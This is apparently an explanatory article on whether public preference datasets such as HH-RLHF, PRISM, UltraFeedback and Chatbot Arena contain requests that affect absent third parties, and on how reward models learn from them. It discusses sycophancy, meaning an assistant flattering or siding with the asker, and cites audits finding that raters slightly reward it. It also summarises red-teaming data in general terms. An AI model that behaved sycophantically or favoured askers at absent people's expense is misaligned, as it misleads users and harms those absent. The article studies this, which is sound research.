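# How Rarely Public Preference Datasets Contain Requests That Affect Absent Third Parties

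## Preference data and requests that affect someone absent

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers from AI models and a record of which answer someone judged better. Developers use these datasets to train chat assistants, and researchers use them to study what people reward in an assistant. The best-known public examples are HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PRISM, the Chatbot Arena releases and Community Alignment. Many prompts in these datasets affect only the person who wrote them. Others also affect someone outside the conversation who might well want a different answer.

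Suppose a manager asks an assistant for a reference letter for a former employee who was good with customers but missed most of his deadlines and left with two written warnings. He has applied to run the delivery schedule at another firm, and the manager, who liked him, wants a warm letter that leaves out the deadlines. Answer A is a page of praise for his work with customers that mentions none of the problems and recommends him for the post. Answer B praises that work just as warmly but recommends him only for similar work, and it comes with a note to the manager that the new firm will rely on the letter when it puts him in charge of a schedule. Both answers help the manager without lecturing her, but Answer B gives more weight to the new employer's interests.

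The manager's letter is a conflict request: a legitimate request in which serving the asker more fully would cost an absent third party something.

### From a comparison to a trained assistant

A rater now picks the better letter. The rater may be the manager herself, a paid annotator or another AI model. The record of the choice contains the prompt, the two answers and a label for the winner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and should be checked. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, probably because it was correct, but the answers also differ in length and caution, and a single record doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

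Raters cannot judge every sentence an assistant will ever produce, so developers use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts the answer that raters would prefer. It is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

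Suppose letter A scores 1.5 and letter B scores 0.5. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. If 70 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. When each prompt has only one label, the developer adjusts the model to make the full set of labels as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the rater made. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

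The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same 73%. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore determine relative rewards but never absolute ones. In practice, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is often better than the alternatives shown without being correct in any absolute sense.

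In the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, an answer's score, r, is a weighted sum of its features, so the difference between two scores is the weighted sum of the differences between their features. If both letters ignore the next employer to the same degree, or protect him equally well, the difference on that feature is zero. Its weight then drops out, and the comparison carries no information about how raters value him. That information comes only from a contrast pair, meaning two answers to one conflict request that differ in how much weight they give the absent third party.

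In the last step, the developer tunes the assistant toward answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and tune directly on the labels. With either approach, if raters tend to prefer letters like A and the data contains enough such pairs for training to pick up that preference, the assistant will shift toward writing letters like A.

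The next employer never gets to rate the letters. The manager who rates her own two letters has a stake in the result, while a hired rater has no stake but knows only the manager's account of the case. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also label the answers. The concern is sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the asker when correction or qualification is called for. Separating the two roles is harder in a conversation of several turns, because someone must choose an answer on the spot before it can continue.

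### Which requests count

A request fits the definition if it affects a person, group or animal who takes no part in the conversation, if that party's interest opposes the asker's, and if the request is legitimate, meaning that a decent person could make it and a decent assistant could help. A request for help with plain wrongdoing is instead a harmful request, for which the expected contrast is between refusing and complying.

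| Request | Affects someone absent? | Do interests oppose? | Legitimate? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that sorts dates in the wrong order | No | – | Yes | Neither |
| Suggest a bedtime routine for an asker who lies awake until two | No | – | Yes | Neither |
| Write a toast for a sister's wedding | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| Write to the landlord about a flatmate who leaves the kitchen filthy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict request |
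| Draft an email pressing a small supplier to wait 60 days for payment instead of 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict request |
| Work out where an ex-partner lives and when she leaves the house, without her noticing | Yes | Yes | No | Harmful request |

The "No" entries are less clear-cut than they look. The date function might be part of a program that ranks job applicants, and the person who can't sleep may share a bed with someone. If indirect effects count, nearly every request affects somebody else. Anyone who counts conflict requests therefore has to say how direct the effect must be, because the count depends on it. A workable rule is to include only effects that a reader can foresee from the prompt itself.

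The conflict requests also differ in how well the absent parties can protect their interests. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) applies the economic term "externalities" to AI, defining them as effects on others who neither agreed to them nor were compensated by whoever benefits. The supplier can refuse the 60 days or raise the price, so a deal that he accepts is hardly an externality. The flatmate can give the landlord her own version. The next employer cannot object to a sentence missing from a letter, because he does not know it is missing. All three requests pass the tests, but the absent party least able to defend himself seems to have the strongest claim on the assistant's attention.

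Legitimacy is the hardest of the tests to apply from text alone. The codebook in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react when an assistant's safety rules get in their way, labels requests as benign, ambiguous or malicious. In the study, the same query, on how to light a fire without matches, appears with two backgrounds: a camper who wants to learn survival skills, and a person who is planning a crime and wants to burn the evidence. Sorting by motive works for cases like that one, but conflict requests fit the scheme badly. The codebook reserves "benign" for requests with a clear and harmless purpose, and the complaint about the flatmate is not harmless to the flatmate. It is not malicious either, and its purpose is too clear for "ambiguous".

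*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, describes such requests more closely. Anthropic lists help with actions that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society" among the things that call for care, though not automatic refusal.

The category of personal advice includes requests that involve no conflict and leaves out others that do. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) has ten seed scenarios for requests with "third-party stakes", where the consequences fall on a specific other person and the assistant has only the asker's account. They include the neighbour complaint and a talk with a relative about a loan, but at least five concern work, purchases or a tenancy: a difficult conversation with a subordinate, a refund claim, an angry email about a supplier's promises, the write-up of an incident on a shift, and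 a dispute over a deposit. A search limited to personal advice would miss most of these.

Much personal advice, by contrast, affects only the asker, as with the bedtime routine. Lasnier and colleagues keep a separate group of scenarios for "self-directed risk", such as putting most of one's savings into a single investment. But even careful topic labels don't establish who could be harmed, and some scenarios in this group also affect other people. One asker plans to drive home through the night after a long shift, which also endangers everyone else on the road. Another wants to resign tomorrow without notice, which leaves an employer short of a worker.

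Business requests add a difficulty, because the prompt may not mention the absent party. The instructions in *DiscernBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in institutional settings, include a hidden-harm label for requests that sound operationally reasonable but would, if carried out, hurt a downstream stakeholder in a way the request does not make obvious. This label covers only some conflict requests. It would not cover the flatmate complaint, because the harm to the flatmate is obvious. It also covers some requests that are not conflict requests, since a request that hides harm to the asker's own firm may not involve a conflict with anyone.

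Lasnier and colleagues also show how answers to such requests can differ when neither refuses. In one example, the asker wants a letter for a young man he mentored at a community garden who is applying for a forestry grant, and he wants it to call the young man a natural leader who handled the seed funding honestly. One answer promises to stress his leadership and integrity, while the other offers to write about his gardening skills and his experience of managing the money. The researchers built 2,000 such pairs and screened them so that both answers complete the task and neither announces its stance. The answers in a pair differ in how much they trust the asker's word, which is not the same as how much weight they give the absent party. The manager in the opening example is telling the truth about her employee, and an assistant that believed every word would still have to decide what the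 next employer deserves.

When the researchers checked 60 examples by hand, the human judgement of which answer was the trusting one matched the intended label in 88% of cases, which gives an idea of how hard such pairs are to build. Agreement would probably be no higher for contrast pairs about an absent person's interests, since readers can disagree about the interests as well as the wording.

### Partiality toward the asker

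Researchers want this kind of data to find out whether human feedback rewards partiality toward the asker, which means giving the asker's interests more weight than equal interests of others. An assistant can be partial without being sycophantic. For example, it can tell the asker bluntly that half the mess in the kitchen is his own, then write the landlord a complaint that mentions only the flatmate's half.

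Suppose letter A benefits the manager by 3 and harms the next employer by 4, while letter B benefits the manager by 2 and harms the employer by 1. A rater who gives the manager's interests a weight of 1 and the employer's a weight of w values A at 3 − 4w and B at 2 − w, and so prefers A when w is below one third. A rater who picks A is therefore strongly partial to the manager. A rater who picks B may also be partial, since someone who gives the employer's interests half the weight of the manager's would make the same choice.

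The example is flawed because the former employee is also absent and, like the manager, benefits more from A. If A is worth 5 to him and B is worth 2, and he gets the same weight w as the employer, the totals become 3 + w for A and 2 + w for B. A then has the higher total at every weight, including full impartiality, so a rater might choose it out of kindness to the employee, with no special regard for the manager. In a better test case, the former employee would make the request himself, so that siding with the asker and helping the employee would be the same motive.

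If feedback does reward partiality, that is not necessarily a defect, since people expect partiality from a lawyer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that, under agency law's duty of loyalty, an AI agent should be loyal to the person it acts for unless its actions would break the law. Under this standard, which goes beyond ordinary helpfulness, a client is harmed if he gets less than the full benefit of the agent's work, even if the result meets his instructions. Applied to the reference letter, the standard favours A, at least as long as the omission is lawful. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) similarly compares an assistant with fiduciary duties to a parental guardian, who must act in a child's best interests, though conversational assistants currently have no such duties.

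These arguments support putting the user ahead of the developer more strongly than they support putting the user ahead of third parties. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that the developer owes to the user. They are aimed mainly at developers who put engagement or retention ahead of the user's welfare. Lange expressly takes no stand on whether fiduciary ideas apply to other ways an assistant can favour one party over another. It is consistent to hold that an assistant must never betray its user for its maker's benefit and that it must also be fair to the user's flatmate. The comparison with a lawyer is also imperfect, because in court the other side has a lawyer too and a judge hears both, whereas nobody represents the next employer while the manager and the assistant write the letter.

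A different defence of favouring the asker appeals to friendship. *Love for Believable AI* (2026) argues that, among humans, a person does not matter in a relationship if the other party behaves identically toward everyone. The paper extends this to AI as a design hypothesis, not a finding. It also concerns preference for one user over other users, built up over time. An asker in a preference dataset is often a stranger with a single question, and it is hard to see what history would entitle him to a friend's favour at a third person's expense.

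By contrast, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation between four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society) and lists favouring the user at society's expense as one way it can fail. *Aligned with Whom?* likewise sets the goal that an AI system should consider the costs and benefits for everyone it affects, not only its operator.

Anthropic takes a middle position, which lets Claude favor the people it acts for a good deal, but within limits. It distinguishes those people from others whose interests Claude should only take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. More generally, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but does not violate the safety codes that protect others. It is less clear how those limits apply to the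 reference letter. Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude itself asserts, and the letter will go out as the manager's words, so the decision depends on how likely and how severe the harm to the next employer is. Two careful raters could judge that differently and choose different letters.

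## How the main public datasets got their prompts

A preference dataset can contain a request like the manager's only if someone had a reason to write one. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to think up the requests in HH-RLHF, while UltraFeedback took its prompts from older collections. PRISM's participants wrote prompts to fit one of three short briefs, and visitors to Chatbot Arena could type whatever they liked. These procedures affect how often requests involve an absent third party and whether those requests are legitimate.

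### Paid workers asking for help

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected HH-RLHF in two parts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the helpfulness part, crowdworkers chatted with a language model and asked it for advice or for help with any text-based task, such as answering questions, writing or editing documents, or discussing plans and decisions. At each turn, the worker who had made the request also rated the answers, picking the more helpful and honest of two before the conversation continued.

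These instructions allow conflict requests, since writing documents covers reference letters and discussing decisions covers what to do about a flatmate. But they don't call for any, and the workers were there to produce conversations, not to settle their own disputes. A worker who needed a topic could describe a real quarrel with her neighbour, but asking for a lasagne recipe would take less thought. Bai and colleagues countered this tendency a little by choosing which workers to keep mainly based on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, and by generally discouraging repetition.

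When the team reviewed its most prolific workers, about 20 of them had written roughly 80% of the data. The share of conflict requests may therefore depend on what a few people found interesting, and one worker who liked writing about office politics could raise it noticeably.

The helpfulness part has about 118,000 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues gathered in batches of 44,000, 52,000 and 22,000. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so they come from roughly 30,000 conversations. Anyone who counts conflict requests has to choose whether to count comparisons or conversations, because 100 comparisons about landlords may come from only 25 disputes. Comparisons from the same conversation are also linked. If a worker picks a one-sided draft of a complaint in the first round, her next message will probably ask for changes to it, and the landlord's side may never come up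 again.

Close calls were the most likely to be missing from the dataset, because workers marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and Bai and colleagues left out every comparison with the weakest mark. For example, if a worker found two reference letters almost equally good, one kinder to the manager and the other fairer to the next employer, her choice might have been left out, even though a study of partiality needs this kind of contrast pair.

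The team left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition but told them that lying isn't helpful. This rule is ambiguous for the reference letter, because workers could apply it to a letter that omits the missed deadlines or only to what the assistant tells the manager. Even on ordinary comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

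### Victims in the red-team prompts

For the harmlessness part, Bai and colleagues instead asked workers to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red teaming, and to choose the more harmful of the two answers at each turn. Workers could seek help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or try to make the model use toxic language. This part has about 44,000 comparisons. Since the workers picked the more harmful answer, developers reverse the labels when they train a model to be harmless.

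*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's red-team work in more detail. The dataset released with it contains 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers. Each attack is a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns. Workers were instructed to make the AI behave badly, and before each attack they wrote a short description of what they planned to try. As with the helpfulness data, a minority of workers produced most of the attacks, with about 50 producing some 80% of them.

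Absent third parties are easy to find here because many of the attacks involve a victim. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label 1,000 of the attacks with up to two of 20 tags each. The most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. When the researchers mapped the full collection, they also found a cluster of 916 attacks that sought personal information and a small cluster about animal abuse. Nearly all of these subjects involve someone outside the conversation who could be harmed, but most of the requests are for clear wrongdoing.

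The same absent person can appear in either kind of request. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant et al., 2024) quotes a prompt from HH-RLHF in which the user wants to rob his dentist after work, and the assistant answers that this is a bad idea and a crime. Suppose the same user instead wanted help with a letter demanding his money back for a filling that fell out, and mentioned that he had ignored the dentist's advice about hard food. In the robbery case, a rater chooses between an answer that helps and one that doesn't, but two good answers to the refund request would both provide a letter. They might differ in whether the letter admits that he ignored the advice, or asks for half the money instead of all of it.

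A rater's choice between the refund letters would show how much weight she gives the dentist's interests. Her choice on the robbery shows almost nothing about that, because someone who sides with the asker in every ordinary dispute can still oppose robbing dentists.

Exceptions are most likely under the tag for non-violent unethical behaviour. A worker might ask for an excuse to miss a friend's party, which many decent people have needed at some time. Ganguli and colleagues found that attacks with this tag succeeded relatively often compared with the other four common kinds, perhaps because they were subtler. But the worker who typed the request was trying to get a bad answer and then chose the worse of two, so the judgement is unusual even when the prompt looks innocent.

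Attackers and reviewers also showed little agreement about what counts as a bad answer. The researchers compared each attacker's own rating of success with those of three reviewers, using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on the original five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure.

### Value classes in HH-RLHF

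Obi and colleagues published the closest thing to a breakdown of HH-RLHF by what is at stake. They drew up seven classes of human values from the philosophical literature, and five annotators assigned one class to each of 6,501 texts from the dataset. In a trial on 200 texts, the annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). The table below gives each class's share of the sample and paraphrases an example from the paper. The last column shows how the distinction between conflict requests and harmful requests applies to those examples.

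| Value class | Share of 6,501 texts | Example | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | Where to get a flu vaccination | Neither |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | Which branch of the military has the most personnel | Neither |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | Robbing a dentist | Harmful request |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | Insulting an ethnic group | Harmful request |
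| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | Feeling more at ease around people | Neither |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | Losing ten pounds quickly | Neither |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | Why an owner may not hit his dog | Harmful request |

None of these examples is a conflict request, though a few examples can't show that the classes contain none. They do show the kinds of prompts that get these labels. The examples for the classes that sound most relevant to absent people, such as duty and justice, read like red-team attacks. The 3.12% for justice and rights is therefore not a sound estimate of how often the dataset deals with a fair balance between an asker and someone else.

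Legitimate conflicts may well fall in the largest class, information seeking. Obi and colleagues put a text in this class when the user wants something specific for immediate, practical use, including for personal and professional needs. A landlord's question about how soon he can make a lodger leave would fit, though the lodger has a lot to lose. Legitimate conflicts could also fall under empathy and helpfulness, which covers how to treat other people. But that class also includes requests for comfort and for ways to show affection, which need not involve a conflict of interests.

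The team then trained a classifier on the hand-labelled texts and ran it on all of HH-RLHF. The released dataset has about 169,000 pairs, somewhat more than the total across the batches in Bai and colleagues' paper. Obi and colleagues classified the chosen and rejected texts separately, for a total of 338,704 texts. They checked 500 of the classifier's results by hand and found that 84% were right. It did worst on empathy and well-being, two of the classes to which a family dispute might be assigned.

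The classifier found almost the same mix of values in the chosen and rejected texts. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. Some similarity is expected because the two texts in a pair share the same conversation up to the final answer. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, so it may not have reached the final answers in longer conversations. Its labels therefore roughly indicate what people asked about, but provide very little evidence of which values the raters rewarded.

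### UltraFeedback's second-hand prompts

UltraFeedback reuses existing prompts, whereas HH-RLHF's were written for the dataset. According to *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of five open preference datasets, UltraFeedback covers more than 60,000 prompts from public collections such as FLAN, Evol-Instruct and TruthfulQA. FLAN turns older language-processing tasks into instructions, Evol-Instruct uses a language model to rewrite simple instructions as harder ones, and TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. These three collections are unlikely to include a prompt about, for example, a real employee's missed deadlines.

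GPT-4 scored answers from 17 language models on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. None of these directly concerns the effect on other people. The manager's reference letter would score higher on instruction following if it left out the deadlines, since she asked for that. It might score lower on honesty, but only if GPT-4 treated the omission as dishonest.

A higher rating for the warmer letter in UltraFeedback would therefore be evidence of how GPT-4 rates responses under those criteria. It might also reflect human preferences, but only indirectly, through the human feedback OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

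The labels are noisy even as a record of quality. Djuhera and colleagues note that GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers in a pair the same score, which made the choice of winner arbitrary. They also scored each pair with a separate reward model, which agreed with the recorded winner in only about 70–80% of cases, even though UltraFeedback was part of its training data. Noise of this size could easily hide a slight difference in how two answers treat an absent person.

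Djuhera and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, assign each prompt to one of 12 task categories. Information seeking made up 49.1% of UltraFeedback, coding 13.4%, and reasoning, mathematics and data analysis together another 15.5%. Conflict requests must be very rare in coding and mathematics, at least if a request counts only when its effect on someone else is foreseeable from the prompt.

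Advice seeking, the obvious category to check for conflict requests, accounts for 3.9% of the prompts, or roughly 2,300. Not all of these will be conflict requests, and there may be others elsewhere, because the categories describe the task the asker wants done, and almost any of these tasks can be done in a way that harms someone else. A request to draft or polish a letter may count as creative writing (6.3%) or editing (2.4%), and planning (3.4%) could include a rota that gives one colleague all the weekends.

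The other general-purpose datasets in the comparison have a similar mix of requests. Advice seeking ranges from 3.1% in TuluDPO, a large mixture that includes data from UltraFeedback, to 6.8% in HelpSteer, where human annotators scored the answers. Switching to one of these datasets might improve the labels, but it wouldn't obviously provide many more conflict requests.

### Controversies and private conflicts in PRISM

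PRISM comes closest to asking people for prompts about their own lives. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. As in HH-RLHF, the person who wrote the prompt rated the answers, in this case on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the model the participant had rated highest.

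The researchers asked each participant for two conversations of each of three types. In unguided conversations, participants could talk about anything. Values-guided conversations had to be about something important to the participant or representative of their values, such as work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture. Controversy-guided conversations had to be about a subject on which people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree.

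The controversy-guided conversations are full of disagreement about what is true or right, but they need not contain conflict requests, which set one person's interests against another's. A participant who asks whether abortion is wrong may have nothing to gain from either answer, and no particular person has to lose by it, even though the answers may lean towards one side of the debate and millions of people may care which.

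Kirk and colleagues found that seven religious and seven irreligious participants had written nearly identical prompts asking whether God exists. The participants' ratings still differed from person to person. This is useful evidence about how people with different beliefs judge the same topic, but the prompts don't involve favoring the asker over an absent third party.

A private conflict, by contrast, may involve no controversy. Two brothers can agree that someone must look after their father while each hopes the other will do it. If one asks for help with a message explaining why he can't do more, his interests oppose his brother's, even though they share every moral principle. The two kinds can also overlap. Someone who wants to write an objection to a homeless shelter on her street is taking part in a public dispute and asking for something that could leave the shelter's future residents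 without a bed.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that a person's preference may conflict with other people's interests. In their example, some participants want an "anti-woke" model that argues with them, while others want neutrality. These participants disagree about how an assistant should behave, and they would disagree even if none of them ever asked for anything that affected someone else.

The values-guided conversations look more promising. Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts by meaning and found 22 topic clusters. Managing relationships, job search, and religion and spirituality were associated with the values brief; abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict, and gender and LGBTQ+ identity with the controversy brief; and recipes, travel and popular culture with unguided conversations. The managing relationships cluster is probably the best place in any of these datasets to look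 for a complaint about a flatmate or a talk with a difficult relative. But it would also include requests that involve no conflict, such as one for ways to show a partner more appreciation.

About 30% of PRISM's opening prompts, from some 2,400 conversations, fitted none of the 22 clusters. Conflict requests could be fairly common among them, because a request about a particular quarrel has details that few other prompts share. A search that relied on the named clusters would miss these conversations.

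Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to answer in 50 words or fewer, to keep participants from getting tired and to stop length from driving their ratings. This limit makes even good prompts less useful. Fifty words is enough for an opinion about abortion or a quick suggestion about a relationship, but it would barely cover the opening of the manager's reference letter. An answer that has to help the asker and also deal with someone else's interests needs some room, so PRISM may contain conflict requests but few clear contrast pairs for them.

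### What visitors bring to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them. Visitors choose their own topics. Some presumably bring real problems, while others want to see which model is cleverer. Kirk and colleagues describe the data as coming from a narrow community and covering a narrow range of subjects, mainly coding and other practical tasks.

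In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) analysed an early release of 33,000 conversations. They kept the 18,319 single-turn English conversations that did not end in a tie, labelled their topics with GPT-4o and merged the topics into 21 categories. More than a third of the prompts were technical, with 27.43% in engineering and technology and 9.92% in computer science and AI. Another 17.48% were in arts and humanities.

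No category covers family, friends or neighbours. Requests about conflicts are most likely to be in business (6.42%), psychology (3.10%), and career and personal development (2.65%), which together hold about 2,200 comparisons. Business could include an email pressing a supplier to wait for payment, but it could just as well include a request for a slogan or an explanation of compound interest. A letter to a landlord might be under language and communication (4.66%), if GPT-4o classified it as a writing task rather than by the subject of the dispute.

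The filtering removed ties and multi-turn conversations before the topic count, which may have excluded some of the most relevant cases. A rater who thinks one answer is kinder to her and the other fairer to her flatmate could reasonably call it a tie, and people who discuss a quarrel often need more than one turn to explain it. The shares therefore describe only the comparisons that remained, which are little more than half of the release.

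Vodrahalli and colleagues also had GPT-4o suggest why each visitor preferred the winning answer. They merged its suggestions into 21 categories, of which the most common were clarity (48.22% of comparisons), thoroughness (39.16%) and accuracy (28.53%). None of the categories is fairness to other people. The closest is perhaps "diversity" (3.16%), which includes both acknowledging other perspectives and offering more options.

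GPT-4o was prompted for the most likely *stylistic* reasons behind each choice, and considering someone else's interests is not a matter of style. If a visitor chose an answer because it was fairer to her flatmate, her choice might have been put under "clarity". The results therefore don't show that visitors are indifferent to how an answer treats absent people.

Arena's later releases are larger, including one from 2025 with about 140,000 comparisons, and their topic shares may differ from those in the early release. As chatbots spread beyond enthusiasts, the mix of visitors may have changed, which could also have changed the share of prompts about everyday problems.

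Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, is larger still, with almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Its conversations are in several languages and have more than one turn. Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt, which leaves raters little chance to express different values. Their main innovation was to generate sets of answers that differed more. The same technique could help produce contrast pairs, but they used it to vary cultural values, and an answer can be more traditional or more secular without being any fairer to an absent third party, such as the flatmate.

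### The procedures side by side

For the datasets broken down above, the table lists who wrote and judged the material and where conflict requests are most likely to be. The last column is a search guide, not an estimate of how many such requests there are.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the answers | Where conflict requests could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | About 118,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers asking for help or advice | The same workers, choosing the better answer | Information seeking; empathy and helpfulness |
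| HH-RLHF, red team | About 44,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers trying to provoke harm | The same workers, choosing the worse answer | Non-violent unethical behaviour, among mostly harmful requests |
| UltraFeedback | More than 60,000 prompts | Existing instruction collections | GPT-4 | Advice seeking; creative writing; editing; planning |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 participants, under three briefs | The same participants | Managing relationships; job search; the 30% outside any cluster |
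| Chatbot Arena, early release | 33,000 conversations | Visitors to the website | The same visitors | Business; psychology; career and personal development; language and communication |

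## Audits that isolated personal and moral requests

Topic categories such as business or information seeking don't show whether a request concerns the asker's own life, or whether the asker's account of other people is fair. Two research teams studying whether human feedback encourages sycophancy sorted prompts by distinctions like these and compared the preferred answers with the non-preferred ones. Neither team counted requests about conflicts.

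*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found sycophancy in a range of AI assistants and concluded that it probably arises in part because people prefer sycophantic answers when they compare responses. If so, a rater with a quarrel might tend to pick the answer that takes her side, and training could then teach an assistant to side with every asker. The later audits check the first step of this argument by examining which answers raters choose.

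### Personal questions in three datasets

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, searched for personal questions in PRISM, UltraFeedback and a set of chats from LMSYS, the research group that launched Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4o label each prompt as personal or not. They defined personal questions as those about the users themselves, including their relationships, feelings, identities or thoughts, and "often asked from a first-person perspective". Their examples included romantic relationships, emotional fatigue and existential dilemmas. They also told GPT-4o to reject any prompt that wasn't in English.

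Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to find 1,404 personal questions: 946 in PRISM, 359 in the LMSYS chats and 99 in UltraFeedback. They don't say how many prompts they searched, so the shares below are rough estimates from the sizes of the datasets. The PRISM questions equal about 12% of its 8,011 conversations, or a somewhat smaller share of its prompts if the search included later turns. The UltraFeedback questions are less than 0.2% of its prompts.

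The LMSYS share is harder to work out. Cheng and colleagues cite LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of about a million conversations, but it has only one answer to each prompt and no votes, so it can't supply a preferred and a dispreferred answer by itself. They explain how they paired the answers in PRISM and UltraFeedback, but not in the LMSYS data. They may have used the early Arena release of 33,000 conversations, which does have votes. The 359 questions would be 1.1% of that release but only 0.04% of the million conversations. These shares differ about thirtyfold, so neither is safe to quote without the other.

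Two-thirds of the personal questions come from PRISM, the only one of the three datasets whose collectors asked people to talk about things that mattered to them. The UltraFeedback count is much smaller and depends heavily on the definition. Djuhera and colleagues classified 3.9% of the prompts, roughly 2,300, as advice seeking. Even if all 99 personal questions belong to that category, they make up only about 4% of it. The two teams used different models and instructions, which may account for part of the gap, but many requests for advice, such as which laptop to buy or how to store tomatoes, aren't personal.

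Many personal questions don't involve a conflict. One example from the search is "I really hate the winter, how do I get through it?" The preferred answer opened with sympathy and then offered tips, while the others went straight to the tips. The choice may show that the rater likes sympathy, but nobody else's interests were at stake.

Other personal questions involve a conflict, though their labels may not show it. Cheng and colleagues built a separate collection of advice questions for testing models and grouped it by topic. Their example for the topic "emotional fatigue" is a question about how to ask someone to repay a loan. This is a conflict request because the borrower would presumably rather keep the money longer. A question from someone exhausted by her job could fall under the same topic without involving a conflict.

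The definition also leaves out conflict requests that aren't about the asker, such as the manager's reference letter and the email to the supplier. Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements of the answers with human judgements, but they report no such check for the search. PRISM could therefore contain more or fewer conflict requests than the 946 questions found.

### Sympathetic and indirect answers

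For each question in PRISM and UltraFeedback, Cheng and colleagues treated the answer with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest score as dispreferred. GPT-4o then looked for four behaviours in each answer:

- emotional validation, such as telling the asker that her feelings are understandable
- indirect language, such as "you might consider" instead of "you should"
- indirect action, such as suggesting a breathing exercise instead of a step that would change the situation
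- accepting the asker's framing instead of questioning it.

The preferred answers were significantly more likely to contain emotional validation and indirect language, but they did not differ significantly in indirect action or framing.

The published version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,445 advice questions from the same three sources and adds a random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. It replaces the two earlier measures of indirectness with one. The table gives the share of answers that showed each behaviour, with differences in percentage points.

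| Behaviour | Advice: preferred | Advice: dispreferred | Difference | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: dispreferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | +5 | 5% | 4% | +1 |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | +4 | 47% | 41% | +6 |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | −1 | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The differences for validation and indirectness are statistically significant in both samples. For a yes-or-no trait, the difference is also the net margin, meaning the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer has more of the trait minus the share in which it has less. Pairs in which both answers validate the asker, or neither does, don't affect the difference for validation. The +5 for validation means that, in 100 comparisons, the validating answer was preferred about five more times than it was rejected. It may have been preferred 5 times and never rejected, or preferred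 25 times and rejected 20.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on preferences rewards what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of the asker's self-image. Their results point in that direction, but the effect is small, even though they compared the best answer with the worst for most of the advice questions. Differences should be easier to find that way than by comparing two middling answers.

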